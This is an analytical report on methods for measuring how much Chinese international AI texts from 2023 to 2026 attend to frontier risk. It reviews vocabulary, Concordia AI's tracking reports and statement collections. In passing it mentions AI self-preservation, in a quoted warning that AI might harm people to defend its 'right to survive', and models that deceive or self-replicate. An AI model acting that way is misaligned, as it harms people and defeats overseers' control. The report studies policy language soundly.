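# Measuring attention to frontier AI risk in China's international AI texts, 2023 to 2026

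## The texts, the Chinese risk vocabulary and what "attention" means

Since 2023, the Chinese government and institutions close to it have issued many texts on artificial intelligence (AI) for readers abroad, including leaders' speeches, diplomatic initiatives, conference declarations, statements at the United Nations and technical frameworks. Analysts have tried to work out whether China has come to say more in these texts about the gravest risks of AI, and how to tell. The answer has some practical importance. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), for example, gathered statements by officials and experts in both countries to inform discussion of possible US-China agreements.

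To measure whether attention to frontier AI risk has increased, an analyst first has to decide which risks qualify, which texts to include, which words indicate those risks and what counts as attention to them. Changing any of these choices can change the result.

### Frontier risk

Frontier risk means severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, or from narrower models in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. It includes help with weapons and cyberattacks, as well as loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that surveys Chinese work on AI safety, says in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that it took its definition from the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

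Concordia AI defines frontier AI by how general a model is and how much harm it could do. Under this definition, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are frontier models, GPT-3 falls below the threshold, and AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which play Go and predict the shapes of proteins, are low-risk narrow systems. Models have improved so much that nearly every chatbot on the market now meets a threshold set at GPT-3.5, so "frontier" may refer to different systems in a 2023 text and a 2026 text.

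Some serious dangers fall outside the definition. Concordia AI leaves out lethal autonomous weapons and most of what English speakers call AI security: protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), its data and the buildings that house it. It includes the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical weapons. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduces a later Concordia AI project that covers four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The project has no separate domain for nuclear and radiological dangers, which the usual abbreviation CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) includes. Under these rules, a Chinese warning about an arms race in military AI does not count, however grave it is.

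### The kinds of text and their authority

A speech by the top leader carries the most authority. Xi gave one, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* ("Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance"), on 17 July 2026 at the opening of the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual gathering in Shanghai (Xi, 2026). In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the event, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that Xi gave his richest earlier speeches on AI at study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, and that outsiders saw only summaries of them.

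Other Chinese bodies repeat the wording of such a speech, which shows its authority. Two months later, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), whose preface opens with a word-for-word passage from Xi's speech. The next day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun closely paraphrased Xi's closing passage when he answered questions about American warnings, as PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported. A leader's words can therefore appear in several texts, and anyone counting statements has to decide whether to count them once or each time they appear.

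The next group of texts is the initiatives that the foreign ministry promotes. China put forward its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and Xi's 2026 speech lists later ones on capacity-building and on international cooperation. These documents set out what China would like other states to agree to. They do not regulate Chinese companies, but they can prompt domestic work. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), for example, was written to implement the 2023 initiative. Other state bodies also address foreign audiences. Around the time of the 2026 conference, the internet regulator issued an initiative on the governance of AI agents, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning body, issued an action plan on development cooperation.

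The weight of a conference declaration is harder to judge. WAIC produced a declaration on global AI governance in 2024 and a Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 conference credits the plan with detailed safety proposals but calls its implementation unclear. Premier Li Qiang opened that conference, so the plan has the state's endorsement, but its effect inside China is uncertain. Joint declarations raise a separate difficulty, because their wording on frontier risk shows what Beijing could accept, which may not be what it would have written alone. The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed with the United States and others at the 2023 summit, is one example.

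Statements at the United Nations record the government's position, usually through a mid-ranking diplomat, and the meeting's agenda largely determines what they cover. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* mentions two from 2026. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. In September, Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative, urged caution over military AI, the kind of statement that Concordia AI's definition excludes.

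Technical frameworks are longer and more specific, but they are not binding. TC260 has issued three editions of its framework, in 2024, 2025 and 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drew up the latest edition with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The Chinese text and the full English version that follows it total 130 pages. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), writing after the second edition, treats the framework as evidence of how China's AI policy community thinks about risk, and as a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps of regulation. Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* sorts China's domestic AI governance into layers, from overarching national guidance through regulations to voluntary standards and local measures. The frameworks are closest to the voluntary standards.

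Expert reports have the least formal authority, although most of the relevant experts have some connection to the state. Yao and colleagues' *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026) is an example in English. It comes from a Fudan University centre that the Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) lists among the official launches. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes, also has links to the state. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) find its leaders' claim to government support credible but the exact relationship unclear, and add that academics in China often carry policy ideas to the leadership. A warning from such an expert is weak evidence of the government's own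 views, but somewhat better evidence of the advice it receives.

More authoritative texts tend to be shorter. A leader's speech has room for only a few sentences on risk, so each probably went through many drafts, whereas a 130-page framework can list nearly every danger anyone has proposed. If an analyst pools the two and counts words, most of the count will come from the framework.

### The vocabulary

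Eight Chinese terms do most of the work in searches for frontier risk.

| Characters | Romanisation | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 安全 | *anquan* | safety and security, in one word |
| 可控 | *kekong* | controllable; the property of being under control |
| 失控 | *shikong* | loss of control |
| 前沿 | *qianyan* | frontier, leading edge |
| 灾难性 | *zainanxing* | catastrophic |
| 生存风险 | *shengcun fengxian* | existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival |
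| 通用人工智能 | *tongyong rengong zhineng* | general AI, or AGI: a system able to do most intellectual work that people do |
| 对齐 | *duiqi* | alignment: making a system's behaviour match human intentions and values |

*Anquan* causes the most trouble. English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and misuse, and "security" for protection of the AI system itself against attack. Concordia AI explains that 人工智能安全, "AI *anquan*", covers both, and it writes "AI safety/security" where the meaning is unclear. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the newsletter ChinAI, uses the same form for the title of a Chinese research report. Official translators choose whichever word seems to fit the sentence, so English readers cannot tell that the translator made a choice. The ambiguity also makes *anquan* alone a poor search term in Chinese.

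*Kekong* and *shikong* share the character for control but are used quite differently. *Kekong* means "controllable" and doesn't specify who is in control. Arcesati notes that officials may use it to mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, among other things. It also appears in an official formula that recurs with little change, "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). *Shikong* refers to the moment when control fails, so it more closely matches the risk of an AI system escaping its operators. A writer can also express that concern without either word. Xi's demand that AI stay "always under human control" uses 控制, the ordinary word for control, so a search for *shikong* would miss it.

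*Qianyan* means "frontier", but by itself it does not carry the technical sense of "frontier" in "frontier AI". Xi calls AI as a whole 前沿技术, "frontier technology", and means only that it is new and advanced. *Zainanxing*, "catastrophic", describes the size of a harm, while "frontier" describes the system behind it. Singer and colleagues note that people often link catastrophic risks to the most advanced systems and so discuss them as frontier AI risks. The two categories overlap heavily, but an attack on a power grid with a modest AI tool could be catastrophic without involving a frontier model.

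The last three terms come from debates among researchers. Wasil and Durgin began their Chinese searches with 通用人工智能, as the most common Chinese expression for general AI, and through it found 生存风险 and 对齐. Officials also want general AI. Concordia AI's 2024 report describes local policies on AGI or large models whose main aim was to speed up development, so the phrase can occur many times in a document that barely mentions danger. *Duiqi* (对齐) is an everyday verb for lining things up, and it means AI alignment only in a technical context.

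### Four meanings of attention

Even after an analyst has settled on the texts and the words, "attention" can mean any of four things. A *mention* is a reference to the risk, which the analyst can count or record as present or absent. A *share* is the part of the text that deals with the risk, measured in words, sentences or sections. A *rank* is the risk's place among other risks or aims, which an author may state or a reader may infer from the order of the text. A *duty* is something someone has to do about the risk.

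These can diverge widely, as a clause near the end of Xi's speech shows. In the official English version, Xi calls on the audience to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (防范失控的措施越要及时完善).

The speech contains the word *shikong*, so it shows attention in the first sense. The share is tiny, at eight words of English in a speech of well over a thousand. It grows many times over if the analyst also counts the earlier paragraph on risk awareness and human control, and nothing in the speech determines which figure is right.

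How highly the speech ranks loss of control is a matter of interpretation. Loss of control comes last of three demands in its sentence, after the right direction for AI and precise regulation, but the sentence is in the speech's closing passage, which is a prominent position. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group reads placement this way in the DigiChina forum, treating the prominence of another phrase about risk as a sign of the leadership's posture. Neither position shows whether Xi thinks loss of control is more or less urgent than other risks, such as criminals misusing AI. An explicit ranking would show this, like the one described in the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*. In that case, a state-affiliated think tank acknowledged loss-of-control risks from general AI but gave them medium-to-low priority because it thought them unlikely in the near term.

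Xi's clause imposes almost no duty on anyone. The English version says "we must", but the grammatical subject in the Chinese is the measures themselves, and the clause names no one who should refine them and sets no deadline. By contrast, a provision that Wasil and Durgin quote from TC260's 2024 security requirements for generative AI tells service providers to treat with caution any model that can deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself. That wording assigns the duty to an identifiable group, even if "caution" leaves them a lot of latitude. Xi's clause would therefore count as attention to loss of control if coders record mentions, but not if they record specific duties.

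### Methods of measurement

Analysts have measured this attention in five main ways. Tracking reports survey the same field at intervals and report what has changed. The archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter lists a 2026 edition of the organisation's survey, with a companion website. Collections of statements, like Wasil and Durgin's, bring together what officials and experts have said in public on a chosen subject. Coding assigns documents or passages to categories by written rules. One safeguard coders use is review by a second editor, which is marked as pending for the summary in *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), a record in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Keyword counts tally chosen words across a corpus, a set of texts selected by a stated rule. In close reading, an analyst works out what a single document's wording commits anyone to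 and who stands behind it, as the Carnegie Endowment did with TC260's framework.

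## Concordia AI's State of AI Safety in China reports, 2023 to 2026

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* is the main series of tracking reports. Most of its many figures describe research papers, research groups and meetings. The May 2024 edition and a shorter review of 2024 cover China's speeches, initiatives and declarations in prose. The series offers informed judgement about these international texts but very little measurement of them.

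### The organisation and its editions

Concordia AI calls itself the only social enterprise in China that focuses on AI safety and governance. In 2024 it divided its work into advising on safety and governance in China, building up technical safety research there, and promoting international cooperation. It also hosts conferences and runs the *AI Safety in China* newsletter.

Concordia AI released the first edition on 23 October 2023 (*AI Safety in China #4*). Its chief executive, Brian Tse, gave copies to other attendees at the Bletchley summit. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), a forum post that reproduces the executive summary, names the publisher as Concordia Consulting and gives the length as about 160 pages. The summary covers domestic governance, international governance, technical research, expert views, companies' self-governance and public opinion. Concordia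 described the report as the first it knew of that tried to map the whole field.

The second edition, a set of 107 slides, appeared on 14 May 2024 and kept the same six subjects. In early 2025 Concordia AI published a shorter review of 2024, which dropped public opinion as a subject. A full edition followed later in 2025. The most recent edition came out on 14 July 2026 with an interactive website, according to Concordia AI's newsletter archive. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), the notes to a podcast episode about a trip to China, lists the 2026 report's authors as Gabriel Wagner, Erik Lindblad, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse. Ng and Tse also wrote the 2024 edition, with Jason Zhou. That continuity probably helps where the series depends on the authors' judgement instead of a written rule.

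The editions come at uneven intervals and cover periods of different lengths, so their totals are hard to compare without converting them to monthly rates. The 2026 edition covers July 2025 to June 2026, so it ends just before Xi's speech at the World AI Conference (WAIC) and well before the third edition of TC260's framework. Readers have to consult the newsletter for Concordia AI's reading of those two texts.

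### Counting papers

Concordia AI's most careful count is of technical papers. For the May 2024 edition, it collected preprints and papers on frontier models that had been released since April 2023 and to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It sorted them into alignment, robustness (how well a model withstands attack or disturbance), monitoring, and a broader category called systemic safety. Later figures come from updated versions of the same database.

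| Period | Papers a month | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 | *The State of AI Safety in China*, May 2024 |
| The next six months | nearly 15 | *The State of AI Safety in China*, May 2024 |
| 2023, from April | about 7 | Concordia AI, review of 2024 |
| 2024, to mid-December | 18 | Concordia AI, review of 2024 |
| Mid-2026 | 50 to 60 | The Cognitive Revolution, from Concordia AI's website |

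Output clearly rose, although the rows overlap and so don't form a single series. The size of the rise is less certain. The Cognitive Revolution describes growth from "a couple of papers a month in 2023", whereas Concordia AI's own figures for that year show seven a month. By mid-2026, output had grown seven- or eightfold from the higher figure, or at least twenty-five-fold from the lower one. The podcast's host may have been looking at the earliest months of 2023, or Concordia AI may have revised the database since.

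The review of 2024 also shows the risk of inferring a trend from one edition. Publication held steady that year, and Concordia AI suggested that interest might have levelled off after the jump that followed ChatGPT, but eighteen months later the monthly figure had roughly tripled.

"Frontier" in this count describes the model a paper studies, regardless of how serious the risk is. The total includes work on watermarking and deepfake detection as well as work on chemical weapons and power-seeking models. In May 2024, Concordia AI reported that evaluation papers were focusing more on power-seeking and on chemical and biological misuse, but it gave no separate monthly figure for these topics. The total could have doubled without any increase in research on catastrophic harm.

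The paper count also depends on which models researchers use. Suppose a team in Beijing has been testing small language models for weaknesses since 2021, and in late 2023 repeats the same tests on Llama 2. The database would exclude the earlier papers and include the new one, although the team is no more worried about safety than before. Some of the rise from 6 to nearly 15 papers a month must have happened this way, since large models were spreading through Chinese laboratories at the time. It is impossible to tell how much from the published averages without also counting the excluded papers.

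Concordia AI acknowledges that the rule excludes many relevant papers on smaller models, but says it chose the rule to get a clearly defined dataset in which it could have high confidence. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, makes up a very small part of the edition's total, partly because much of that work uses smaller models.

### Why 13 research groups became 11

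In October 2023, Concordia AI counted at least 13 notable Chinese laboratories working on AI safety. In May 2024, it listed 11 key research groups. Despite the lower number, Concordia AI reported that interest had risen.

The list shrank from 13 groups to 11 mostly because Concordia AI set a stricter threshold. To qualify in 2024, a group needed at least one researcher who had been an "anchor author" on three or more frontier safety papers in the past year. Anchor authors are the last two or three authors listed on a paper, who usually guided the research. Concordia AI removed five groups that had published too little relevant work since 2023. It also merged two Tsinghua University entries, because Professor Huang Minlie led the relevant work at both, and added four groups, including ByteDance's Responsible AI team.

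The list would probably have grown under the old, looser threshold. If the five removed groups still met it, the list would have reached 16, even with the Tsinghua merger, and any new group that met only the old threshold would have raised the total further. This estimate is rough because the five might have failed the old threshold too. Still, the four additions fit Concordia AI's account of growing interest better than the reported total does.

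By December 2024 the list had grown from 11 groups to 24. Concordia AI noted that total publication had stayed steady and suggested that more researchers were making frontier safety their main focus. But the list could also have grown without any rise in interest, because the counting period may have lengthened. The review repeats the three-paper requirement without the words "over the past year", and the database by then covered about twenty months instead of thirteen. If papers from the whole period counted, a researcher who published one every six months would have missed the threshold in May and met it in December without publishing any faster.

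### Counting meetings

In the May 2024 edition, Concordia AI also counted eight unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. These were either Track 2 meetings, between experts outside government, or Track 1.5 meetings, which officials also join. Two of the eight focused mainly on frontier safety and governance. Concordia AI called such discussions a growing but still minor part of the dialogues.

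Two in eight is a quarter, but two is very few compared with the at least 40 dialogues that Concordia AI estimated between China and the United States alone. With so few cases, one new series of meetings would noticeably change the share. The count is also better evidence about the people who organise dialogues, many of them foreign, than about what the Chinese government writes.

The review of 2024 comes closer to measuring language. Concordia AI counted sessions, or "forums", by the words in their titles at three large conferences that central government ministries support. A forum counted as an AI forum if its title contained a word such as "AI", "Intelligent", "Large Model" or "Robot", and as a safety or governance forum if the title also contained a word such as "Safety", "Governance", "Law", "Trustworthy" or "Ethics". Every forum at WAIC counted as an AI forum because the conference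 has AI in its name.

At WAIC, safety and governance forums rose from ten of 133 in 2023 (7.5%) to 15 of 107 in 2024 (14%). Part of that increase came from the smaller total, since 15 of 133 would have been about 11%. The World Internet Conference had no safety and governance forums in 2023, when it held one AI forum, and two of four in 2024. The Zhongguancun Forum, a science and technology conference in Beijing, had none in either year, out of six AI forums in 2023 and seven in 2024.

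Title words are a loose test for frontier risk. A session on AI and copyright law would pass, because the count covers "safety and governance", a much wider subject than the one the series is meant to track. The test also misses some relevant discussions. None of the seven AI forums at Zhongguancun in 2024 qualified, yet speakers at two of them discussed safety, including a Tsinghua professor who wanted better data for evaluating large models.

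One of the 2024 WAIC sessions was Concordia AI's own Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum, whose title clearly meets the test. Excluding it lowers the share only to about 13%, so the finding still holds. But Concordia AI had helped to produce some of the interest in safety that it was measuring. It hosted another forum at the 2025 conference and one more in 2026.

### What the scope leaves out

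The series leaves out AI security and autonomous weapons. This matters more for government texts than for research papers, because much of what Chinese officials write about *anquan* falls outside the series' scope.

TC260's February 2024 standard on generative AI names long-term risks such as self-replication, but Concordia AI noted in the May 2024 edition that it attaches no concrete measures to them. Nearly all of the standard's specific duties concern content: where training data comes from, what it contains and what the model produces. For example, a company must check at least 4,000 samples of its training data, and 96% must comply.

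China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) gives a political reason to keep the content rules in view. It argues that the search for common ground on catastrophic risk can hide how far the Communist Party's aims shape Chinese AI, and that parts of the state's view of safety are themselves unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Concordia AI describes the content rules at some length, and says in its review that the February standard tests for material that violates "core socialist values". But it doesn't count these rules as frontier safety, so a trend line based on its definition could rise while political content still took up most of the regulators' effort.

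The boundary is also unclear in practice. The 2024 edition excludes AI security but includes the robustness of frontier models to adversarial attack. It leaves out autonomous weapons to focus on non-military risks, yet the review of 2024 prominently features the China-US agreement that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Neither choice is unreasonable, but a coder strictly following the written scope would exclude the nuclear agreement.

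### How the series treats international texts

Concordia AI's May 2024 edition codes some of the documents it covers. It sorts the safety measures in local government policies into seven kinds, such as alignment, early warning and supervision before release. It also sets out the key provisions of two expert drafts of a national AI law. For three research funding calls, it gives the share of topics that include safety: two of six, one of 11 and one of 19.

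The edition contains no comparable analysis of the international texts. The closest is a note on the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States proposed and China co-sponsored. Concordia AI pointed out that the first four sections deal with development and digital divides, and that provisions relevant to frontier safety appear in the sixth. It did not measure what share of the text those provisions take up, though this would have been easy to add.

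Concordia AI's summaries of the same event can differ between publications. Premier Li Qiang answered a question about AI governance at Davos in January 2024. In May 2024, Concordia AI summarised him as discussing red lines that AI must not cross "in order to avoid existential risks", along with human control and benefits for most of mankind. In its review of the year, it summarised the same appearance as a remark that human control over AI is a red line. Both summaries may be fair, but an analyst who coded them instead of the transcript would record a mention of existential risk in the first and none in the second.

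Concordia's conclusions about China's international position also changed. In the executive summary in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, from October 2023, Concordia found that China had recently stepped up its efforts to make AI a subject of international cooperation, with the new Global AI Governance Initiative as the main evidence. Concordia also saw official interest in keeping AI under human control and preventing misuse by extremist groups. It warned that cooperation would depend on the venue, because China clearly preferred the UN.

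By May 2024 Concordia AI had reached a bolder judgement, writing of "a growing convergence of views on AI safety among major powers" since early 2023. It based this on China's decisions to sign the Bletchley Declaration, issue a joint statement on AI with France, and open an intergovernmental dialogue with the United States. These diplomatic acts are fairly weak evidence of how much attention Chinese texts give to frontier risk. The Bletchley text does call for research on frontier AI safety, and the French statement refers favourably to Bletchley. But the dialogue with the United States had not yet met, and the hints that it would cover frontier safety came largely from American officials.

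The same edition also contains contrary evidence. Concordia AI found no apparent focus on frontier safety among China's top leaders, who were promoting faster development and stronger safety together. It found only a brief reference to safety topics in a statement on AI cooperation with Africa. In the previous six months, China had also announced nothing on the scale of the 2023 initiative. "Convergence" may still be a reasonable description of China's diplomacy in that period, but it would be a mistake to cite it as a finding that coverage of the gravest risks had increased in Chinese texts.

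The review of 2024 puts more weight on capacity-building, which means helping other countries develop and use AI. China's UN resolution in July and the action plan that Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced in September were both about capacity-building. The review also covers frontier risk. For instance, it includes the WAIC declaration, which called for preventing the use of AI for hacking and by terrorists. Concordia AI concluded that China's leaders treated AI governance as a diplomatic priority. Governance is a broad subject, so this conclusion doesn't show how much attention they gave to loss of control.

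The Cognitive Revolution describes the 2026 edition's companion website as an explorer for the database of papers and research groups. This suggests that the most developed numbers are still about research, though the report itself may also code speeches and declarations.

### The newsletter and the document list

The newsletter covers developments between editions, usually with a few key takeaways followed by longer summaries. Some of its most useful entries record what a text leaves out. *AI Safety in China #24* notes that China's arms control white paper raised the danger of combining AI with dual-use chemicals but did not address other AI-driven CBRN risks or cyber misuse. This is more useful for measurement than a general remark that the paper "discusses AI risk", because a coder can mark each danger as present or absent.

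Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* is similarly restrained about summit diplomacy. It reports that Xi told Donald Trump their countries had good prospects for cooperation on AI, but notes that Xi did not elaborate and that the American side did not acknowledge discussing the subject. In its assessment, talks at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum had so far focused more on developing AI than on making it safe.

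Counting newsletter items over time would be a poor way to measure attention. Concordia AI looks for safety news to include, so the headlines will mention frontier risk whether statements about it are common or rare in China. The schedule has also varied, starting as fortnightly in 2023. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) was unusually long and covered three months, because staff had been busy with the French AI summit and other research. In September 2026 Concordia AI sent two briefs within a fortnight, one on the regulator's warnings about loss of control and biological risks and the other on TC260's new framework.

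Someone who combines the newsletter and the annual review without checking dates could also count the same event in two different years. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's speech at Davos in January 2025, in which he compared safety measures to the brakes on a car, appears in the newsletter for early 2025 and among the "key developments in 2024" in the annual review.

The document list may be the more valuable tool for studying language. Concordia AI keeps a running list of China's domestic and international AI governance documents, and researchers who code Chinese texts have used it as a starting point. If Concordia AI adds an older declaration that it had missed, that year's count rises, and a previously calculated trend may no longer hold. Anyone who uses the list as a corpus needs to save a dated copy and decide separately which entries count as texts for foreign readers.

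### Closeness to the subject

Concordia AI is part of the field it surveys. It stated in a conflict-of-interest slide near the end of the 2024 edition that it had no government or political affiliation or funding. It also disclosed that it advises on policy in China and had taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, but said that none of this business related to the report. The slide does not name the companies, so readers cannot check whether any of them appear in the report.

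Concordia AI's closeness to its subject helps it find evidence, much of which is obscure and in Chinese. When Li Qiang visited AI laboratories around the annual political meetings of March 2024, Concordia AI searched the public material and found only one reference to safety, on a presentation slide that one institute had prepared for him. An analyst in Washington would probably have missed it. In July 2026, the host of The Cognitive Revolution attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University and could find no English-language coverage of it.

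Concordia AI also has ties outside China. Ng worked on the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to the host of a Carnegie Council interview also titled *The State of AI Safety in China*. She and her colleagues know which Chinese statements foreign safety researchers will find significant. That knowledge is useful, but it may lead them to pick the statements that sound most familiar abroad.

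One reason to worry that the reports are slanted is that Concordia AI promotes international cooperation on AI safety, which looks more promising if China appears concerned about the same dangers as everyone else. Concordia AI also assesses bodies it belongs to or works with. The 2024 edition rates the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance as the alliance's most active group on frontier safety. A slide near the end lists, among Concordia AI's achievements, its selection as deputy chief expert of what appears to be the same committee. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab is one of the 11 key research groups, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes a later partnership between Concordia AI and the lab on managing frontier risks.

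Selection is most explicit in the review of 2024. For its section on expert opinion, Concordia AI chose to concentrate on experts who had expressed concern about frontier risks, while acknowledging that others disagree. This is a sensible way to find out what worried experts think, but it cannot show how common the worry is or whether it is spreading, because experts who were not worried were left out.

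In the same review, under a heading about standards with an expanding focus on frontier safety, Concordia AI mentions only in a footnote that the latest draft of TC260's generative AI standard had dropped the reference to long-term risks. The heading may be right overall, since TC260 had by then published its first safety framework and proposed new standards on loss of control and cyberattacks. But the new draft covered frontier risk less than the previous one, and that change should have been reported in the main text.

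However, the reports include many findings that a mere advocate would have played down. In May 2024 Concordia AI reported that China had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in six months and that developers seemed to have done little about frontier risks. It also reported a fall from 13 groups to 11, although a looser threshold would have given a more flattering number. In its separate monitoring of model risk, it ranks Chinese models behind the leading American ones on safety.

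Press coverage can make the series sound more conclusive than it is. Sixth Tone, a Chinese English-language outlet, read the first edition as showing "a clear rise in interest in AI safety". In the same article, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the ChinAI newsletter, said more specifically that the momentum came from laboratories and researchers, especially at leading universities, as well as from policy. The counts of papers support his point about researchers.

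Any slant would do the most harm in the passages on diplomacy, because there is no guide to how speeches were chosen for summary or sentences for quotation. To check those choices, a sceptic would have to collect the texts again and code them independently. The paper count is easier to check, since an outsider can open the database, read the guide to its method and repeat the work.

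## Studies that collect and code Chinese statements and documents

We know of no published count of frontier-risk terms across China's international AI texts, although Chinese-language journals may contain one. Some of the closest studies collect statements by Chinese officials and scientists, many made to foreign audiences, but don't count anything. Others code large sets of documents, by hand or by machine, but the documents are mostly domestic and the coding usually covers much more than frontier risk.

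### Statements chosen because they mention extreme risk

Wasil and Durgin based their Chinese search on the terms for general AI, existential risk and alignment. They used simplified characters because their subject was mainland China, and they gave priority to officials and to academics at institutions that regularly advise the government. They used English translations where these existed, and Durgin translated the rest. They focused on statements that acknowledged extreme risks or other threats to safety and security, and did not try to describe the debate about how likely those risks are.

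The paper prints 12 quotations from Chinese sources, seven on safety and five on cooperation. Three of the safety quotations come from one TC260 standard. Two of these concern illegal or politically unacceptable content, and the third, on deceptive and self-replicating models, is the only government passage on frontier risk among the seven. The other four safety quotations come from scientists. One of them, Fang Binxing of Guangzhou University, warned in 2020 that AI systems might harm people to defend their own "right to survive".

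Wasil and Durgin attribute four of the five quotations on cooperation to China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. These four cover testing by level of risk, a UN institution, open sharing of technology and fairness between countries, and none mentions loss of control or weapons. The collection therefore contains no passage on extreme risk from an international text that China wrote alone. The closest text is the Bletchley Declaration, which they list separately as a joint statement.

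Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because they show the thing under study, as Concordia AI did with worried experts in its review of 2024. This method can prove that something exists. For example, one genuine quotation would refute the claim that no senior Chinese scientist worries about superintelligence. But it cannot show how common a view is or whether it is spreading. Suppose 20 of 200 official statements on AI mentioned loss of control in one year, and 40 of 800 did three years later. A collector would find twice as many quotations, although the share of statements mentioning it had fallen from 10% to 5%.

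Wasil and Durgin acknowledge that their method was subjective and that they did not examine trends statistically, but they still write that an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars has expressed concern about existential risk. This may well be right, but their sample can't support the word "minority" because it doesn't show how common the concern is.

The same problem affects *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a three-page memo from July 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American organisation that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The memo compiles "key statements" to show a Chinese desire to coordinate on AI. It gives no rule for choosing them, so the list is purposive, meaning that each item was picked to support a point.

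Seven of the memo's 12 entries concern the Chinese government or agreements it joined. As MIRI quotes them, only two of the seven mention AI getting beyond human control: Xi's speech of July 2026 and a July 2023 statement to the UN Security Council by Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador. Zhang said that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press the stop button at critical moments. His warning came three years before Xi's and is at least as explicit. Xi outranks Zhang, but whether such warnings came from higher-ranking officials over time is uncertain without checking what Xi said in 2023 and what ambassadors said in 2026.

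Wasil and Durgin do not quote Zhang's statement, although it comes from a Chinese official and predates their paper. A keyword search that started from "general AI" could easily have missed it, because the excerpt in the memo never uses that term.

MIRI's list needs checking against the original texts. Its quotation from Xi's closing passage uses an ellipsis to omit the two demands before the one about loss of control, which makes that one look like his only demand. MIRI also dates the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association to June 2025, whereas Singer and colleagues' article for the Carnegie Endowment gives February 2025. The memo cites that article, published on 16 June 2025, for the association's leadership, so MIRI may have mistaken the publication date for the founding date. An analyst who used the June date to compare Chinese statements from before and after the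 founding would put four months of texts in the wrong period.

Yi Zeng, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, appears in four of the 12 entries, so a reader who skims the list could mistake him for several people. He has warned about human extinction for years, including at the UN, and his views are easy to find in English.

### The same texts read for state control

In March 2026 the Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, published a very different reading of China's international texts. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that they promote sovereignty and state control while offering few commitments on individual rights. She quotes the Global AI Governance Initiative on respecting other countries' sovereignty and obeying their laws. MIRI quotes the same document on a UN institution for AI, and Wasil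 and Durgin quote it on testing by level of risk. All these passages are in the initiative. Readers can't tell from the quotations which subject takes up the most space, but they could find out by counting the sentences on each.

Wang did not code her documents either. Her main evidence is a table of five texts from 2024 and 2025, with an excerpt from each under a heading about state-centric language and opposition to Western dominance. She evidently picked the excerpts to fit the heading, so she too selected on the outcome, though a different one. One excerpt, from an action plan on cooperation between China and Africa, opposes "ideology-based bloc confrontation" and affirms the one-China principle but doesn't mention AI.

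Her findings about omissions are the most useful for measurement. She reports that China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan calls for the protection of personal privacy but does not address access to information or freedom of expression. Readers can check that claim against the whole document, and a single passage on free expression would refute it. A list of quotations cannot be refuted this way, because the quoted sentences are in the speech whatever the rest of it says.

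Wang's and MIRI's descriptions of the language are compatible, because a government can want AI to stay under human control and also want each state to have full authority over AI within its borders. They disagree about what foreigners should conclude from that language. Neither publication has a coding scheme with categories for both human control and state authority, which would at least let readers compare how much space each subject receives.

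### Coding domestic documents by hand

The most careful hand-coded study is *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025). They collected 44 documents in April 2024 and coded them line by line in the original languages. Most of the documents dated from 2023 or later, but the researchers included some from as early as 2021 where material was scarce, particularly for Chinese companies. They adapted the categories used by AGORA, the database of AI laws and policies, and added one for dangerous capabilities. A passage could receive several codes.

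They left out international declarations to see how each country states its priorities to a domestic audience. Their results therefore don't cover China's speeches and initiatives for foreign audiences, but they could serve as a baseline if someone applied the same codes to those texts.

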